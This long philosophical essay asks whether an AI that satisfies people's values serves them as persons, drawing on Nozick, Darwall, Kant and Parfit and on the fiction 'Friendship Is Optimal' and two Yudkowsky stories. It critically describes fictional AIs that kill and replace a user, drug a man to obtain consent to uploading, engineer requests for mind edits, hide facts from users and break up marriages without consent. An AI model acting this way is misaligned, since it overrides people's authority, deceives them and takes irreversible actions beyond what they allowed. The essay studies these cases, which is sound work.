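# Whether Satisfying People's Values Is Enough to Serve Them as Persons

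## What satisfying values and serving a person each mean

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in line with human goals, wishes or values. Much of this research assumes that the task is to find out what someone values and then build a system that brings it about. It remains an open philosophical question whether a system that learned a person's values without error and made the world match them would have served her, or could still have wronged her. Philosophers argued about the parts of this question, under headings such as well-being, paternalism and personal identity, long before anyone tried to build such a system.

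Suppose Ana, a fifty-two-year-old piano teacher, has told her AI assistant that she wants her opera to reach the stage, her brother to have company, her pupils to do well, and her house to be calm and happy. The AI calculates that Ana gets in the way of most of this because she worries and revises. One night it kills her painlessly and replaces her with a contented woman who looks like her and knows enough about her life to pass for her. All of Ana's wishes then come true. The opera opens in the spring, her brother comes to dinner on Sundays, her pupils pass their exams, and the house is calm and happy.

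The list of Ana's values may have been too short. She never mentioned that she wished to stay alive, or to finish the opera herself, because it did not occur to her that she needed to. If so, the AI's goal was badly specified, and a system that satisfied all of her values would protect her. But the AI may instead have related to Ana in the wrong way, however long the list was, because it treated her as a source of wishes and kept her only while those wishes gave it a reason to. These explanations call for different fixes, and telling them apart requires defining some terms.

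### Getting what one values and feeling that one has it

A person's *stated values* are what she now says she wants or shows she wants by her choices. Her *reflective values* are what she would want after learning more and thinking better. Ana might say she wants to move to the coast, but she might want to stay put if she knew how few pupils she would find there. *Value satisfaction* means that the world matches a person's values, whether or not she feels satisfied. Either kind of value can be satisfied, and a system that aims to satisfy one will sometimes have to frustrate the other.

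The clause about feeling matters because an easy way to please people is to alter their feelings directly. In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Nozick (1974) imagined a tank in which neuropsychologists stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses her experiences two years at a time, and while inside she does not know she is in a tank. Nozick expected that most of us would refuse to spend our lives this way. He inferred that we care about more than how life feels from the inside. In his view, we want to do certain things rather than just experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct.

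In a second version, from 1989, Nozick described a man whose friends only pretend to admire his work, whose wife is secretly unfaithful and whose children detest him. The man never finds out, and he feels wonderful. But he wants the admiration, fidelity and love to be real, as well as to enjoy them. By the standard of value satisfaction his life is going badly, and an AI that arranged it for him would have failed. The argument depends on readers' reactions, and some say they would get into the tank. Nozick asked them to notice whether their first impulse was to refuse, and whether they overruled it only afterwards because of a theory that only experience counts. Someone who values only experience loses nothing in the tank by her own standards.

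Nozick added other, less familiar machines to fill the gaps. A transformation machine turns the user into whatever sort of person she would like to be, so far as she can change and still be herself. A result machine produces in the world any result that she would have produced. The result machine is much closer to Ana's case than the tank is, because its products are real. The opera exists and the audience hears it. Nozick found all of these devices disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us". He did not rest his case on desire, writing in 1989 that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. If he is right, getting whatever one wants is not the basic standard, even when one really gets it. This claim is much stronger than the one about feelings, and the tank alone does not establish it.

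### Why alignment research aimed at preferences

Most alignment researchers set out to build systems that would change the real world in ways people wanted, rather than experience machines, and they came to preferences largely because simpler targets failed. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) reviews the possible targets. A system that follows instructions to the letter gives people what they asked for rather than what they meant, as happened to King Midas when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Something similar happened in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where a software agent that had learned to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A system that follows intentions does better, but people can intend foolish or harmful things, and a very fast system will face choices about which nobody has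 formed any intention.

Preferences looked more workable because behaviour leaves a record of them. Welfare economists had long studied how to infer wants from choices, and a technique called inverse reinforcement learning could recover a reward function, the numerical score that a person's behaviour seemed to maximise. Engineers could then hope to avoid writing down a theory of the good. Preferences also suited reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximise total reward over time. Gabriel observed that it will probably be easier to align such agents with moral theories that also tell us to maximise something. A preference ranking converts readily into a score, whereas a right that marks out what nobody may do to a person, whatever the benefit, is harder to express in that form.

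The trouble with preferences as people reveal them is that people choose badly, from ignorance or addiction, and also that they adapt. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's remark that someone who has known only misfortune may reconcile herself to deprivation, and so may ask for little. This pushes researchers from stated towards reflective values, or what Gabriel calls informed preferences: what I would want if I were rational and informed. That filter removes mistakes of fact and of reasoning. It does not remove every wish to harm oneself or others, since a well-informed person can still have one. (Gabriel keeps the word "values" for beliefs about what is morally good. The sense in which Ana has values is wider, and takes in anything she cares about.)

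In practice, much of the field seems to have stayed with preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) scored 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 against a set of questions about each paper's idea of value. They found that 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation, which means choosing whatever scores highest on a single scale. Typically, people or other AI models pick the better of two answers, and developers train the model to give answers like the ones picked.

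These figures probably overstate the case somewhat. Smart and colleagues built their sample from papers that cite four well-known works, most of them about training systems on human feedback, so it will lean towards papers that rely on preferences. The sample also stops in 2024. The people who classified the papers agreed about 85% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or on principles, which is respectable. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, so the finding that 53% of papers assumed fixed values deserves little weight. Still, only a very large bias could make a minority look like 82%. Critics have written a lot about this habit of relying on preferences.

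### Respect, and why it differs from care

The best-known account of what serving Ana might involve, beyond making the world match her values, comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant says to treat humanity, in yourself and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. "Merely" matters because people often use one another as means without wrongdoing. A diner uses a cook to get dinner, for example, but the cook took the job and can leave it. The Kant scholar Allen Wood, quoted in Dean's *The Peculiar Idea of Respect for a Capacity* (2021), identifies "humanity" in this sense with the capacity to set ends according to reason, rather than with the species.

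The part of Kant's rule about means fits Ana's case rather badly, because the AI did not use her for any purpose beyond satisfying her own wishes. The part about ends fits better. The AI pursued the ends Ana had set but destroyed Ana, who might have dropped the opera next year and taken up sailing. For a Kantian, the value lies in the person, who can always set new ends, rather than in her satisfied wishes, which can stay satisfied without her.

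The philosopher Stephen Darwall divides valuing a person for herself into two attitudes, care and respect. According to his *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), to care for someone is to want her good *for her sake*, which takes more than wanting her good to exist. A man can come to want money for its own sake through long association with what it buys, and someone could likewise come to want another person's good to exist without any concern for the person. A machine that maximises a score labelled "Ana's welfare" is, at best, in that position.

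Darwall also denies that a person's good is the same as what she values, even rationally. If they were the same, nobody could knowingly sacrifice her own good for something she valued more. A depressed man can agree that an evening with friends would be better for him and not see why that matters. An environmentalist can devote her life to a forest that will not grow back until long after her death, and it is hard to believe that the forest will benefit her as much as she cares about it. Darwall instead defines a person's welfare as what one ought to want for her insofar as one cares about her. So a system could satisfy a person's values and leave her welfare low, or vice versa.

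Respect, like care, is directed at the person herself, but it concerns what she holds good from her own point of view and her standing to act on it. Darwall (2006) gives an example in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*. A middle-aged daughter comes back to stay with her parents, who think she should eat her broccoli. They recognise that making her own choices is good for her, weigh that against her diet, and conclude that she will be better off in the long run if they nag her. If they are right, care favours the nagging but respect forbids it, and Darwall thinks respect should govern. The parents' fault, if they go ahead, is that they ignore her *authority*, meaning her standing to decide the matter, which is different from her getting the outcome she would like. When she was a toddler, her refusal counted only as evidence about her welfare, but now it has weight of its own.

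Darwall thinks that treating authority as one more good to maximise misses what a claim is. Suppose that interfering with one person's choice would shock a bystander out of interfering with a third person's choice in exactly the same way. There will be one interference whether or not you act, so if the absence of interference were just a good to produce, you would have no reason to prefer holding back. Darwall's view is that the first person has a claim against you, which gives you a reason not to interfere with her, whatever the bystander then does. Anyone who thinks that only outcomes matter will find this puzzling, and the disagreement is an old one in moral philosophy. It matters for AI because a system designed to maximise authority as an outcome will override Ana whenever doing so leaves more people in charge of their lives.

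The distinction also helps explain why preferences appealed to so many people. Darwall conjectures that utilitarians and economists moved from pleasure to preference less because satisfying preferences makes people better off than because people seem entitled to something like a vote in what concerns them. If so, much of the appeal of preference-based alignment comes from respect for people. But a system can give someone the outcome they would have voted for without giving them a say.

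### What matters in survival

In the original case, Ana is clearly dead. Her successor knows some facts about her life but has none of her memories. Other versions are harder to judge. The AI might scan Ana's brain, destroy it and build an exact copy, or it might leave her alive and adjust her temperament a little each week until she stops worrying. Whether Ana survives in these versions depends on what it takes for a person to continue existing. We would also need to decide whether survival in that strict sense is what we should care about.

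The most influential account, Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), starts from an imaginary Teletransporter. A scanner on Earth records the exact state of all the traveller's cells while destroying his brain and body, and a machine on Mars builds a replica out of new matter. The replica wakes with the traveller's memories and even the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some readers consider this a fast way to travel, while others think the traveller has died and somebody else now has his memories.

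In the Branch-Line Case, a new scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages his heart, so he will die within days. He talks over a screen to his Replica, who promises to love his wife, bring up his children with her and finish his book. They are plainly two people, since when one pinches himself the other feels nothing. This is uncomfortably like Ana's situation, except that this successor has everything in his mind that the original had.

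Parfit distinguishes *qualitative* identity, which is being exactly alike, from *numerical* identity, which is being one and the same thing. Two white billiard balls can be qualitatively identical, but they are not numerically identical. If one is painted red, it is still numerically the same ball, though it no longer resembles its earlier self. People who worry about their own future usually worry about numerical identity, or whether anyone alive next year will be them. On what Parfit calls the Physical Criterion, a future person is me only if enough of my brain continues to exist as that living person's brain and has not divided between two people, so teletransportation would kill me. The Psychological Criterion instead requires continuity of memory, intention and character, and some versions of it allow the Replica that teletransportation creates to be me.

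Parfit thinks this dispute matters less than we assume. He is a *reductionist*, meaning he believes a person's continued existence just consists in such physical and psychological facts, with no soul or other extra fact. Part of his evidence in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters* comes from epileptic patients whose surgeons had cut the fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. In his simplified version of the tests, a patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right, and reads a question asking which single colour he sees. One hand writes "red" and the other writes "blue". There seem to be two streams of consciousness, neither aware of the other. For a reductionist, "one person with a divided mind" and "two people who share a body" describe the same outcome, and no further fact would settle which it is.

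Parfit's main argument takes division a step further. Suppose that surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and that both patients wake up with his memories and character. He cannot be identical with both, because they are two people. Yet his relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. Parfit concludes that identity cannot be what matters. David Lewis resisted this conclusion by arguing that there were two people all along, who shared their early stages as two roads may share a stretch. His account keeps identity and what matters together, but it requires counting two people before the operation.

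According to *What Matters in Survival*, Parfit held that what matters is Relation R, which is psychological connectedness and psychological continuity with the right kind of cause. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering last summer or carrying out a plan made in March. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links, so it can span a woman's lifetime even if in old age she remembers nothing of her childhood. Parfit accepted any cause, including a scanner. He therefore maintained that the prospect of the man on the Branch-Line is "about as good as ordinary survival" (Parfit, 1987).

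Many people find that very hard to believe. W. V. Quine questioned the whole method, suggesting that our past needs gave the phrase "same person" its meaning and that it may have no force in circumstances so remote from them. Parfit answers that the stories bring out beliefs about ourselves, not about words. That seems a fair defence of telling the stories, but it supports his verdict less, because accepting the verdict means giving up one of the strongest of those beliefs, namely that the man with the failing heart is about to lose nearly everything.

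The two approaches therefore give opposite answers about copies. A perfect replica of Ana preserves Relation R, so on Parfit's view she loses little or nothing that matters if it replaces her. Anyone who thinks she survives only if her own brain does, and that this is what she should care about, would say she dies. The approaches disagree in the same way about an *upload*, a running computer copy of a person's mind, often made by destroying the brain, but they agree that Ana's actual successor does not preserve what matters.

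Gradual change is a different problem. Parfit mentions a wooden ship that remains the same ship through fifty years of repairs, although none of its original timber is left, and an artist who destroys a self-portrait by repainting it, bit by bit, into a portrait of his father. The weekly adjustments to Ana could be like either. Each week she keeps nearly all the memories and intentions of the week before, so continuity holds throughout, but after ten years there may be hardly any direct connection left to the woman who began the opera. People also lose some of these connections in ordinary life, and we do not call it death. If the weekly adjustments are worse than growing older, that must be partly because of who made the changes and how, which a theory of survival does not cover.

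### Four questions

Ana can lose out in several ways, and a system that avoids one may still cause another. We can use four questions to distinguish them in any case where something satisfies a person's values.

- *Does the person continue?* With copies and uploads the answer may depend on whether one asks for the same living brain or for Relation R. It also matters whether her *perspective* goes on, meaning the particular standpoint from which she experiences, judges and chooses.
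- *Are changes to their values their own?* People change their minds through argument, experience and age. A system can also change them because the new values are easier to satisfy, and the person may feel just as content afterwards.
- *Do they decide?* This asks about authority and not about results. Even if a perfect copy is as good as survival, Ana might refuse to step into the scanner, and a correct forecast that she would come to be glad of it is not her consent.
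- *Could someone else take their place without loss?* If a successor with equally satisfied values would do just as well by the system's measure, then Ana matters to the measure only as a place where satisfied values occur. Her AI passed its own test on the night it killed her.

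## Friendship Is Optimal: an AI that satisfies values by uploading everyone

Unlike Ana's AI, which never asked her permission, the AI in *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a novella published under the pen name Iceman, may not upload anyone or alter anyone's mind until the person agrees. Most people agree. By the end of the story, humans are extinct, the Earth has become computer hardware, and most of the people who used to live there are ponies in a simulation, where nearly all of them are happy. Since this AI has rules about consent, we can use the story to work out what such rules would have to contain to protect anyone.

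### A game character with one goal

The novella is fan fiction based on the animated series *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. According to TV Tropes, a wiki where fans catalogue plots and storytelling devices, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game called *Equestria Online* from a studio run by Hanna, a leading expert on AI. Hanna builds CelestAI to run the game. CelestAI looks and talks like the show's Princess Celestia, and its one drive is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies".

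Hanna has reasons to hurry. An AI she made for an earlier game showed signs of wanting to take over the world, and her studio switched it off. Other programmers are building AIs less carefully than she does. One of them, who is depressed, accidentally creates a system that is about to release a plague that would force every human face into something like a smile, but CelestAI destroys the system in time.

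CelestAI does much better than the smile machine, which pursued an outward sign of happiness and would have missed nearly everything people care about. CelestAI learns what each player values and supplies it, including difficulty for those who like it. A lonely student called David, for example, becomes a unicorn named Light Sparks and has to learn magic from nothing, almost certainly because he values starting from scratch.

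CelestAI uploads people because it can control a simulated world far more completely than the real one. Uploading destroys the body and runs the mind as a pony inside the game. Many of the first people to upload are terminally ill. A girl whose mother abuses her runs away to an upload centre and becomes a pegasus filly. Then people who do necessary but unrewarding jobs start to leave, which makes life worse for everyone who stays and gives them more reason to leave too. A few decades later the last man on Earth dies, still refusing to upload, and CelestAI converts the planet into hardware to run the simulation. It then does the same to the rest of the galaxy and to other galaxies.

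A system can make a person's values match the world by changing either one, and CelestAI changes both. Sometimes it changes the world to avoid changing the mind. For example, ponies are vegetarian, so it grows plants that taste of meat for people who enjoy meat. But it also changes the mind of everyone it uploads. New arrivals can move a pony's body as if they had done it for years, know the right social gestures, and find other ponies attractive. The phrase "through friendship and ponies" rules out every world in which a person remains human, so CelestAI has to adapt each person's mind to life as a pony.

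### What each rule permits

CelestAI is not allowed to upload people without their consent or to coerce them, but Hanna's code defines both consent and coercion. Under her definition, a person consents by saying the right words. The person does not have to be informed, be sober, or understand what will happen. Her definition of coercion does not cover arranging someone's circumstances until uploading is the best option left.

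*Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*, a TV Tropes page of unsettling second thoughts about the story, points out another gap in the rule. CelestAI will keep asking however often someone refuses, and it will accept a yes said in anger or frustration. That yes is final, no matter how many refusals came before it. Suppose a woman is so opposed to uploading that she has only a one per cent chance of saying yes on any given day. If the days are independent, the chance that she has still not said it after *n* days is 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below ten per cent after about 230 days and below three per cent after a year. CelestAI would also be working to raise the daily chance. The last man on Earth shows that refusal is possible, but few people are stubborn enough for the rule to protect them.

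The rule on editing minds looks stricter. CelestAI may change someone's mind only if the person fundamentally wants the change and has said or written so. The first condition resembles an appeal to reflective values, which ought to screen out drunken or angry requests. But CelestAI judges what people fundamentally want, and nothing stops it from first arranging their lives so that they come to want the edit and ask for it. This is *engineered consent*, agreement that one party obtains by setting up the conditions in which the other decides, having worked out in advance that they will produce a yes. There is no sharp line between this and ordinary persuasion. A friend who wants you to move to her city will also choose a sunny weekend for your visit, but she cannot control how miserable you will be if you stay where you are, and she can predict your answer wrongly.

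Another rule limits CelestAI to satisfying the values of humans, and Hanna wrote the definition of "human." The definition seems to depend on brain structure, because a six-limbed species in a distant galaxy meets it, and CelestAI persuades its members to upload too. Other intelligent species do not meet it, so CelestAI kills them and uses their planets for hardware, as it did with all the non-human life on Earth. For these aliens, the problem is that Hanna's definition was too narrow, and a broader one would have saved them.

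The line also causes trouble for the people inside it. Some of those who uploaded presumably care whether other civilisations survive, and CelestAI frustrates that wish each time it consumes an inhabited planet, whether or not they ever find out. TV Tropes' contributors ask what would stop it from telling such people a comforting lie. They add that Hanna, who has uploaded and become Princess Luna, now wants above almost everything not to have made a terrible mistake, and that CelestAI can handle this. The easiest way to do so is to manage what she believes. The story does not say that this happens, and CelestAI seldom lies outright, because people who caught it would stop trusting it, but it does leave things out. If it reassures Hanna by leaving out the dead civilisations, it gives her the feeling that her values are satisfied without satisfying them, much as Nozick's tank would.

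CelestAI is also free to create people. Each upload lives in a "shard", a region of Equestria designed for one person or a few, and CelestAI fills it with ponies who suit them. David's shard has about twenty mares for every stallion. These ponies have minds. Butterscotch, whom David befriends in the game while he is still human, gets her own neural network and a slightly revised past once he uploads. According to TV Tropes, Iceman has said that CelestAI values created ponies as highly as humans. The created ponies are perfectly happy with their lives because CelestAI designed them to be.

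The same rule covers much worse cases, as Iceman himself has pointed out. CelestAI makes no moral judgements about the values it satisfies, so for a rapist or a serial killer it can design ponies who are ideal victims. Some of them may even enjoy the treatment, in which case both the attacker's values and the victim's are satisfied. With Ana, it was at least possible that someone had left things off the list of her values. A longer list would not help a pony designed to be a victim, because CelestAI also chose her values. Anyone who thinks CelestAI has wronged her must appeal to something besides those values.

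### What happens to Lars

Lars's story shows these rules at work. He thinks the ponies are girly, but he goes along with the uploading business because it will make him rich. His money then becomes less useful as the people he might have spent it on or with keep leaving for Equestria. CelestAI manoeuvres him into visiting an upload centre to talk, and enrages him by calling him by a pony name, Hoppy Times. At a centre he drinks one virtual beer and becomes drunk. The story suggests that CelestAI put a large dose of alcohol into his blood to make him easier to manipulate. While drunk, he agrees to upload.

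Lars's first month as a pony is horrible. He then learns that CelestAI could have altered his brain so that he enjoyed it, but that he would have refused if it had offered this at the start. He complains that CelestAI should have arranged things so that he would come to want the change. CelestAI stares at him until he realises that it has done exactly that. He asks for the edit, CelestAI makes it, and from then on he spends most of his time getting drunk and having sex, in a shard with close to a hundred mares for every stallion.

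Whether Lars continues depends first on the dispute over copies. TV Tropes' contributors take the physical view, on which everyone who uploaded is dead and Equestria is full of copies who do not know they are copies. Parfit would say that Lars kept most of what matters, though not quite all, since CelestAI adjusted him during the transfer. Some writers of other stories set in Iceman's world, known as the Optimalverse, try to avoid the problem by having CelestAI move the neurons across one at a time while the brain stays awake, so that there is no gap between the old mind stopping and the new one starting. That would make uploading less frightening, but it is harder to say why it should change who is there at the end, since the finished pony could be the same in every detail with either method.

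The edit is more troubling than the upload, even if we assume that Lars survived both. He had a good reason to ask for it, because he was miserable and it would make him happy. People take medication for depression for similar reasons, and we call that treatment. But the doctor who prescribes it did not cause the depression to get the patient to ask. CelestAI knew that Lars would refuse at first, so it withheld the offer for a month while he became miserable enough to ask. His later approval cannot put this right, because CelestAI edited him to enjoy the result, and he would approve whether or not the edit had wronged him.

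He also consented twice, and his consent to the upload was the worse of the two. He was drunk when he gave it, and hardly any legal or ethical system would accept it. He knew what the edit was when he asked for it, but by then his human body was gone and he could not go home, so he was choosing between the edit and more months like the first one. CelestAI had set both options, and it got the words it needed from him while leaving him very little to decide.

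Ana's AI replaced her with someone who was easier to satisfy. CelestAI instead changes Lars himself into a man who is easier to satisfy, and he agrees to each step. This is a strange kind of growth if enough of him survives the edits. Otherwise, the result is close to Ana's case, though reached more slowly. Lars is also replaceable in another way, because anyone who might have missed him can have a companion built to fit them better. In the essayist John David Pressman's reading, CelestAI could meet every social need by itself, but most people would resent living beside something that outdid them at everything, so it gives each of them a cast of friends instead. These friends are real people, and they exist for the sake of one resident's life.

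### Living for ever in Equestria

Iceman allowed other writers to use his setting, and Chatoyance, a prolific author of pony fiction, used it for *Caelum Est Conterrens*, a title that means roughly "Heaven Is Terrifying". Its main character, Síofra, is a middle-aged woman who loves the game. She has to work out what moving to Equestria permanently would mean, and whether she can trust CelestAI, which is offering to take her. Some early readers found it sinister that her console pronounced her name perfectly the first time it spoke to her. Iceman apparently replied that CelestAI would naturally tailor its voice to Síofra, and conceded that his own novella was wrong to have it talk to everybody in the same way. If so, Síofra will have trouble judging whether CelestAI is trustworthy from how it seems to her, because it will present itself in whatever way she needs.

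Permanence is the hardest part of the offer to assess. Uploaded people do not age. In Iceman's story, very few of them tire of life over hundreds of millions of years, partly because CelestAI can remove a person's boredom. Chatoyance has spoken of lifespans in the vigintillions of years (a vigintillion is a one followed by sixty-three zeros). A human-sized mind could not remember a life that long, so it would have to lose old memories to form new ones. It also has a finite number of possible states, so in endless time it would eventually return to one it had been in before. Someone who lives forever must therefore either repeat herself or keep growing. Both seem possible in Equestria, where CelestAI can greatly enlarge a person's intelligence or memory if that would satisfy her values.

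Suppose Síofra repeatedly lives the same excellent century, forgetting it each time. One advantage of this repetition is that she starts each century closely resembling the woman who agreed to upload. But it is hard to say how the hundredth century benefits her. A measure that adds up satisfaction hour by hour would count it as much as the first. However, a person who wants to write a book wants her life to include that book, and once she has written it, she does not obviously gain from unknowingly writing it ninety-nine more times. She also cannot reconsider the arrangement. If she ever came to hate it, she would do so at the same point in every century and then forget.

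Now suppose she grows instead, and each year loses one in a thousand of her remaining direct links to the woman who consented. She has about 37 per cent of them left after a thousand years, and fewer than one in twenty thousand after ten thousand years. As with the weekly adjustments to Ana, continuity survives but connectedness almost disappears. Parfit's Relation R includes both, but it does not settle how to judge a being with full continuity and almost no connectedness.

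Consent does not require that the original Síofra understood and agreed to the being she would become, since nobody at twenty agrees to become a particular seventy-year-old. In a growing life, each stage can look back at earlier stages and accept or refuse the next change. If those decisions are free, the later being is the result of Síofra's own choices, and her distance from the woman who uploaded is not grounds for complaint against anyone. If CelestAI steers each decision as it steered Lars's, a long series of approvals is worth no more than his. Growth therefore looks like the better fate in terms of authority and changes to values, while repetition looks better in terms of likeness to the person who consented.

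People in Equestria can also ask to die, but even then CelestAI makes the decision. It lets some of them die, provided they have asked to and it becomes convinced that death would satisfy their values.

### Readers who want to go there

Iceman wrote the story partly to draw attention to AI safety, and he meant it as a warning, but not everyone has read it that way. According to TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, a page for matters of opinion, some people needed to be told that it was cosmic horror and not wish-fulfilment. Pressman thinks its main effect on readers has been to make them want the pony heaven. Nobody seems to have counted how many readers fall on each side.

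Chatoyance knows that Iceman intended the story as horror but thinks he misjudged his own premise. In *My Recent Polish MLP Magazine Interview!* (2016), she calls the outcome "completely desirable" and defends it by discussing the problem of evil. She asks why children die of cancer if a god knows about every evil, can stop it and is always present. Believers often answer that freedom requires the possibility of evil, but she finds this a hopeless explanation for childhood cancer. She thinks CelestAI shows that a powerful being could prevent evil and leave people free. CelestAI makes every event in a resident's life meaningful and satisfying by that person's own values. In the discussion under the interview, she compares this to the way a good parent keeps as much horror as possible out of a child's early years.

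This seems right as a reply to the theologian, since people can be free without having tumours. But it assumes too much as a defence of CelestAI, because Lars's case raises doubt about whether the residents are still free. The comparison with a parent has a similar weakness. Another commenter objected that a child whose parents do everything for him never learns. More importantly, good parents expect the child to take over. Darwall's toddler grows into an adult whose refusal counts in its own right, but CelestAI has no plan for its residents to take over in this way.

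A more modest case for Equestria is that it is better than this world, whether or not it is the best possible one. Its residents have perfect health, company and very little pain, and much of what people valued on Earth is still there. Someone who is dying of cancer, understands the offer and accepts it has little to complain about, even if uploads are only copies, because she was about to die anyway. Anyone who regards the story as pure horror should account for her situation. The argument is much weaker for people who upload later, because CelestAI's recruiting helped make the outside world so bad.

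Readers who see the story as horror can point to the destroyed species and the designed victims, but those might be faults in Hanna's code that a better programmer could have fixed. A deeper worry is that nobody could tell if things had gone wrong. We usually judge that people are well served because they say so and do not try to leave. In Equestria, the system being assessed chooses what residents know, picks their friends and, with their agreement, changes what they enjoy. They would seem equally content whether the system had served them or ruined them. This does not prove that they are badly off, but it makes their happiness much weaker evidence of being well served than a happy neighbour's would be.

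Chatoyance observes, only as a point about writing, that most Optimalverse stories end soon after the character uploads because what follows is a travelogue about being content. A life can be very good and still make a dull story, so this is no objection by itself. Pressman's explanation of the dullness is more troubling, because he thinks much of the purpose of the games people would play in such a future is to distract them from the fact that they no longer have any destiny apart from the AI's care.

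Some readers hold both views. *Friendship is Optimal* (2016), a post named after the story on the website of a science-fiction setting called the Eldraeverse, says that humanity got "absurdly" lucky compared with everyone else who might create a god by accident, because most people still exist as recognisable minds and have their values satisfied. The post dismisses the worry that uploading breaks the continuity of the self. It does find it "really horrifying" that CelestAI creates thinking beings as instruments for satisfying others, without first checking whether the values they will serve are sane or ethical. It also favours tighter rules on consent. This seems the most defensible reading, because it gives Equestria credit for what its residents have and still objects to how CelestAI treats the people it persuades and the people it creates.

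### Whether anyone is building CelestAI

Iceman has since said that the story was wrong as a forecast. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), he calls it a product of its time. In 2012, people around him expected an AI that thought in symbols and tried to maximise a utility function, a formula that scores every possible state of the world. They expected somebody to write a "seed" program that could repeatedly improve its own source code. Because human values are complex and fragile, the formula would probably be slightly wrong, and the resulting agent's goals would conflict with people's. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, were not developed that way. Iceman argues that they work nothing like CelestAI, pick up human values from text, and do not have utility functions of the kind the theory predicted.

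Iceman has made related claims on the forum LessWrong. In *All of iceman's Comments + Replies*, he writes that deep learning systems do not look as if they will "FOOM", slang for a sudden runaway increase in ability. He also thinks the usual method of training them does not look likely to produce a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on its makers. One commenter objected that he had misremembered the prediction. According to the commenter, nobody had expected a runaway before AI systems could develop their own code without a skilled programmer working closely with them, and they had not yet reached that point. If that account of the prediction is right, the absence of a runaway up to then was not much evidence against it.

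Pressman considers the retraction premature, although he also explores similar ideas. His caution seems reasonable, but Iceman's point does count against the part of the story that depends on a formula. A system that had learned from human writing what people mean by "consent" would be less likely than CelestAI to count a drunk man's agreement as consent because a definition allowed it, or to treat an alien civilisation as raw material because of a clause about brain structure.

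CelestAI's treatment of Lars over that first month depends much less on how it was built. It knew him well, it controlled what he heard and when, and it scored better once he agreed. A system with no utility function could be in the same position. Experiments are needed to find out whether real assistants already change the preferences they serve.

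## Two stories by Eliezer Yudkowsky about improvements people did not want

CelestAI needed people's consent to upload or edit them, but no consent is required in two stories that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2009. Yudkowsky was one of the first people to argue at length that an AI much smarter than humans could be dangerous even if its makers meant well. In *Failed Utopia #4-2*, an AI separates all men from all women because it can make each of them a better partner. In *Three Worlds Collide*, an alien species sets out to free humanity from suffering. Most people in both stories object, although they would soon be happy with the result.

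### An AI that parts couples for their own good

Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell on Mars. He is younger, and a fingertip he lost years ago has grown back, but his wedding ring is gone. A woman is crying in the corner. She is the most beautiful woman he has ever met, and she came into existence five minutes ago. A withered figure appears and tells Stephen, in the style of a fairy tale, that a programmer built an AI to make people happy. He gave it 107 precautions, including that it should never want to lie or tamper with anyone's mind. The AI then became vastly more capable in about three hours, sooner than the programmer expected, and acted.

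The AI had concluded that men and women can make each other only somewhat happy. Each sex wants something too different from what the other is, and the AI would have had to alter people's minds to change that. So it sent the men to Mars and the women to another planet, and created a new kind of person to live with each group. Stephen's companion, a *verthandi*, is conscious and afraid that he will hate her for something she did not do.

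The AI says that people will be considerably happier starting in about a week, and nothing in the story suggests it is wrong. It has also ended ageing and lethal violence. Yudkowsky told readers that he would probably press a button to swap the real world for this one, because people are dying now and the survivors would have longer to build a better AI. The AI also understands Stephen. It knows exactly how people would have wanted it programmed if they had foreseen the consequences. Although it tells him that he is not really mistaken to object, his objection is not on its list of prohibitions.

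Stephen never disputes the forecast, but he objects that he is married to Helen and does not want this. The AI answers that he made promises to her that he would not willingly break, so it broke the marriage for him. It adds that Helen will not stay faithful for the decades he would need to reach her.

Judged by the first night, the programmer chose the wrong target when he asked for happiness. A system that aimed at value satisfaction would have left Stephen with Helen, since he values being with her. But if Stephen comes to love his new companion and stops wanting Helen back, the world will match his values again. The AI will have changed him without touching his mind, by changing his surroundings, and the precautions did not forbid that. CelestAI's mind edits changed Lars in a similar way, but faster.

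One of the precautions requires the AI to die once ninety per cent of humanity has asked it to. When Stephen asks, the count stands at about 89.8 per cent, and moments later the AI vanishes. Its changes remain, so the marriages it ended are not restored. The rule gives people a little authority, but their refusals count only collectively and only after the AI has acted. The result also depends on timing, because most people asked while they were still in shock. If the AI had waited a week before introducing itself, the count might have stalled. One reader thought the story would be more disturbing if the count had begun to fall as people grew comfortable.

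### Why a better partner is not a gain

If Stephen loved Helen only for her qualities, he would have little to complain about. The verthandi is more beautiful, and the AI has made her suit him better than any human could. He would feel like a man given a better car in place of his old one. Nozick remarked in 1989 that people in love are not looking to "trade up", and most of us would doubt that a man who wanted to do so loved his wife. It is harder to explain why refusing the better partner is reasonable rather than mere habit.

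The philosopher J. David Velleman, in *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999), explains it by the kind of value a person has. He takes from Kant a contrast between price and dignity. Something with a price can be exchanged for an equivalent without loss. A person has dignity, which has no equivalent, and the right response is to appreciate her in herself and not by comparison with alternatives. Velleman thinks respect and love are both responses to dignity. We owe everyone respect, while love also lowers the defences we normally keep up against other people. On this view, Stephen loves Helen because her looks and the way she acts let him see in her a value that everyone has. If he then compared her with the verthandi and chose whichever was better, he would be treating her as something with a price.

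On Niko Kolodny's account in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), Stephen's reason for loving Helen is instead that she is his wife, the woman with whom he has shared secrets, promises and a daughter. Her qualities may explain why the relationship began, but the relationship now gives him reason to care about her. Stephen would not have that reason to love the new woman, even if she surpassed Helen in every quality, because they have no history together.

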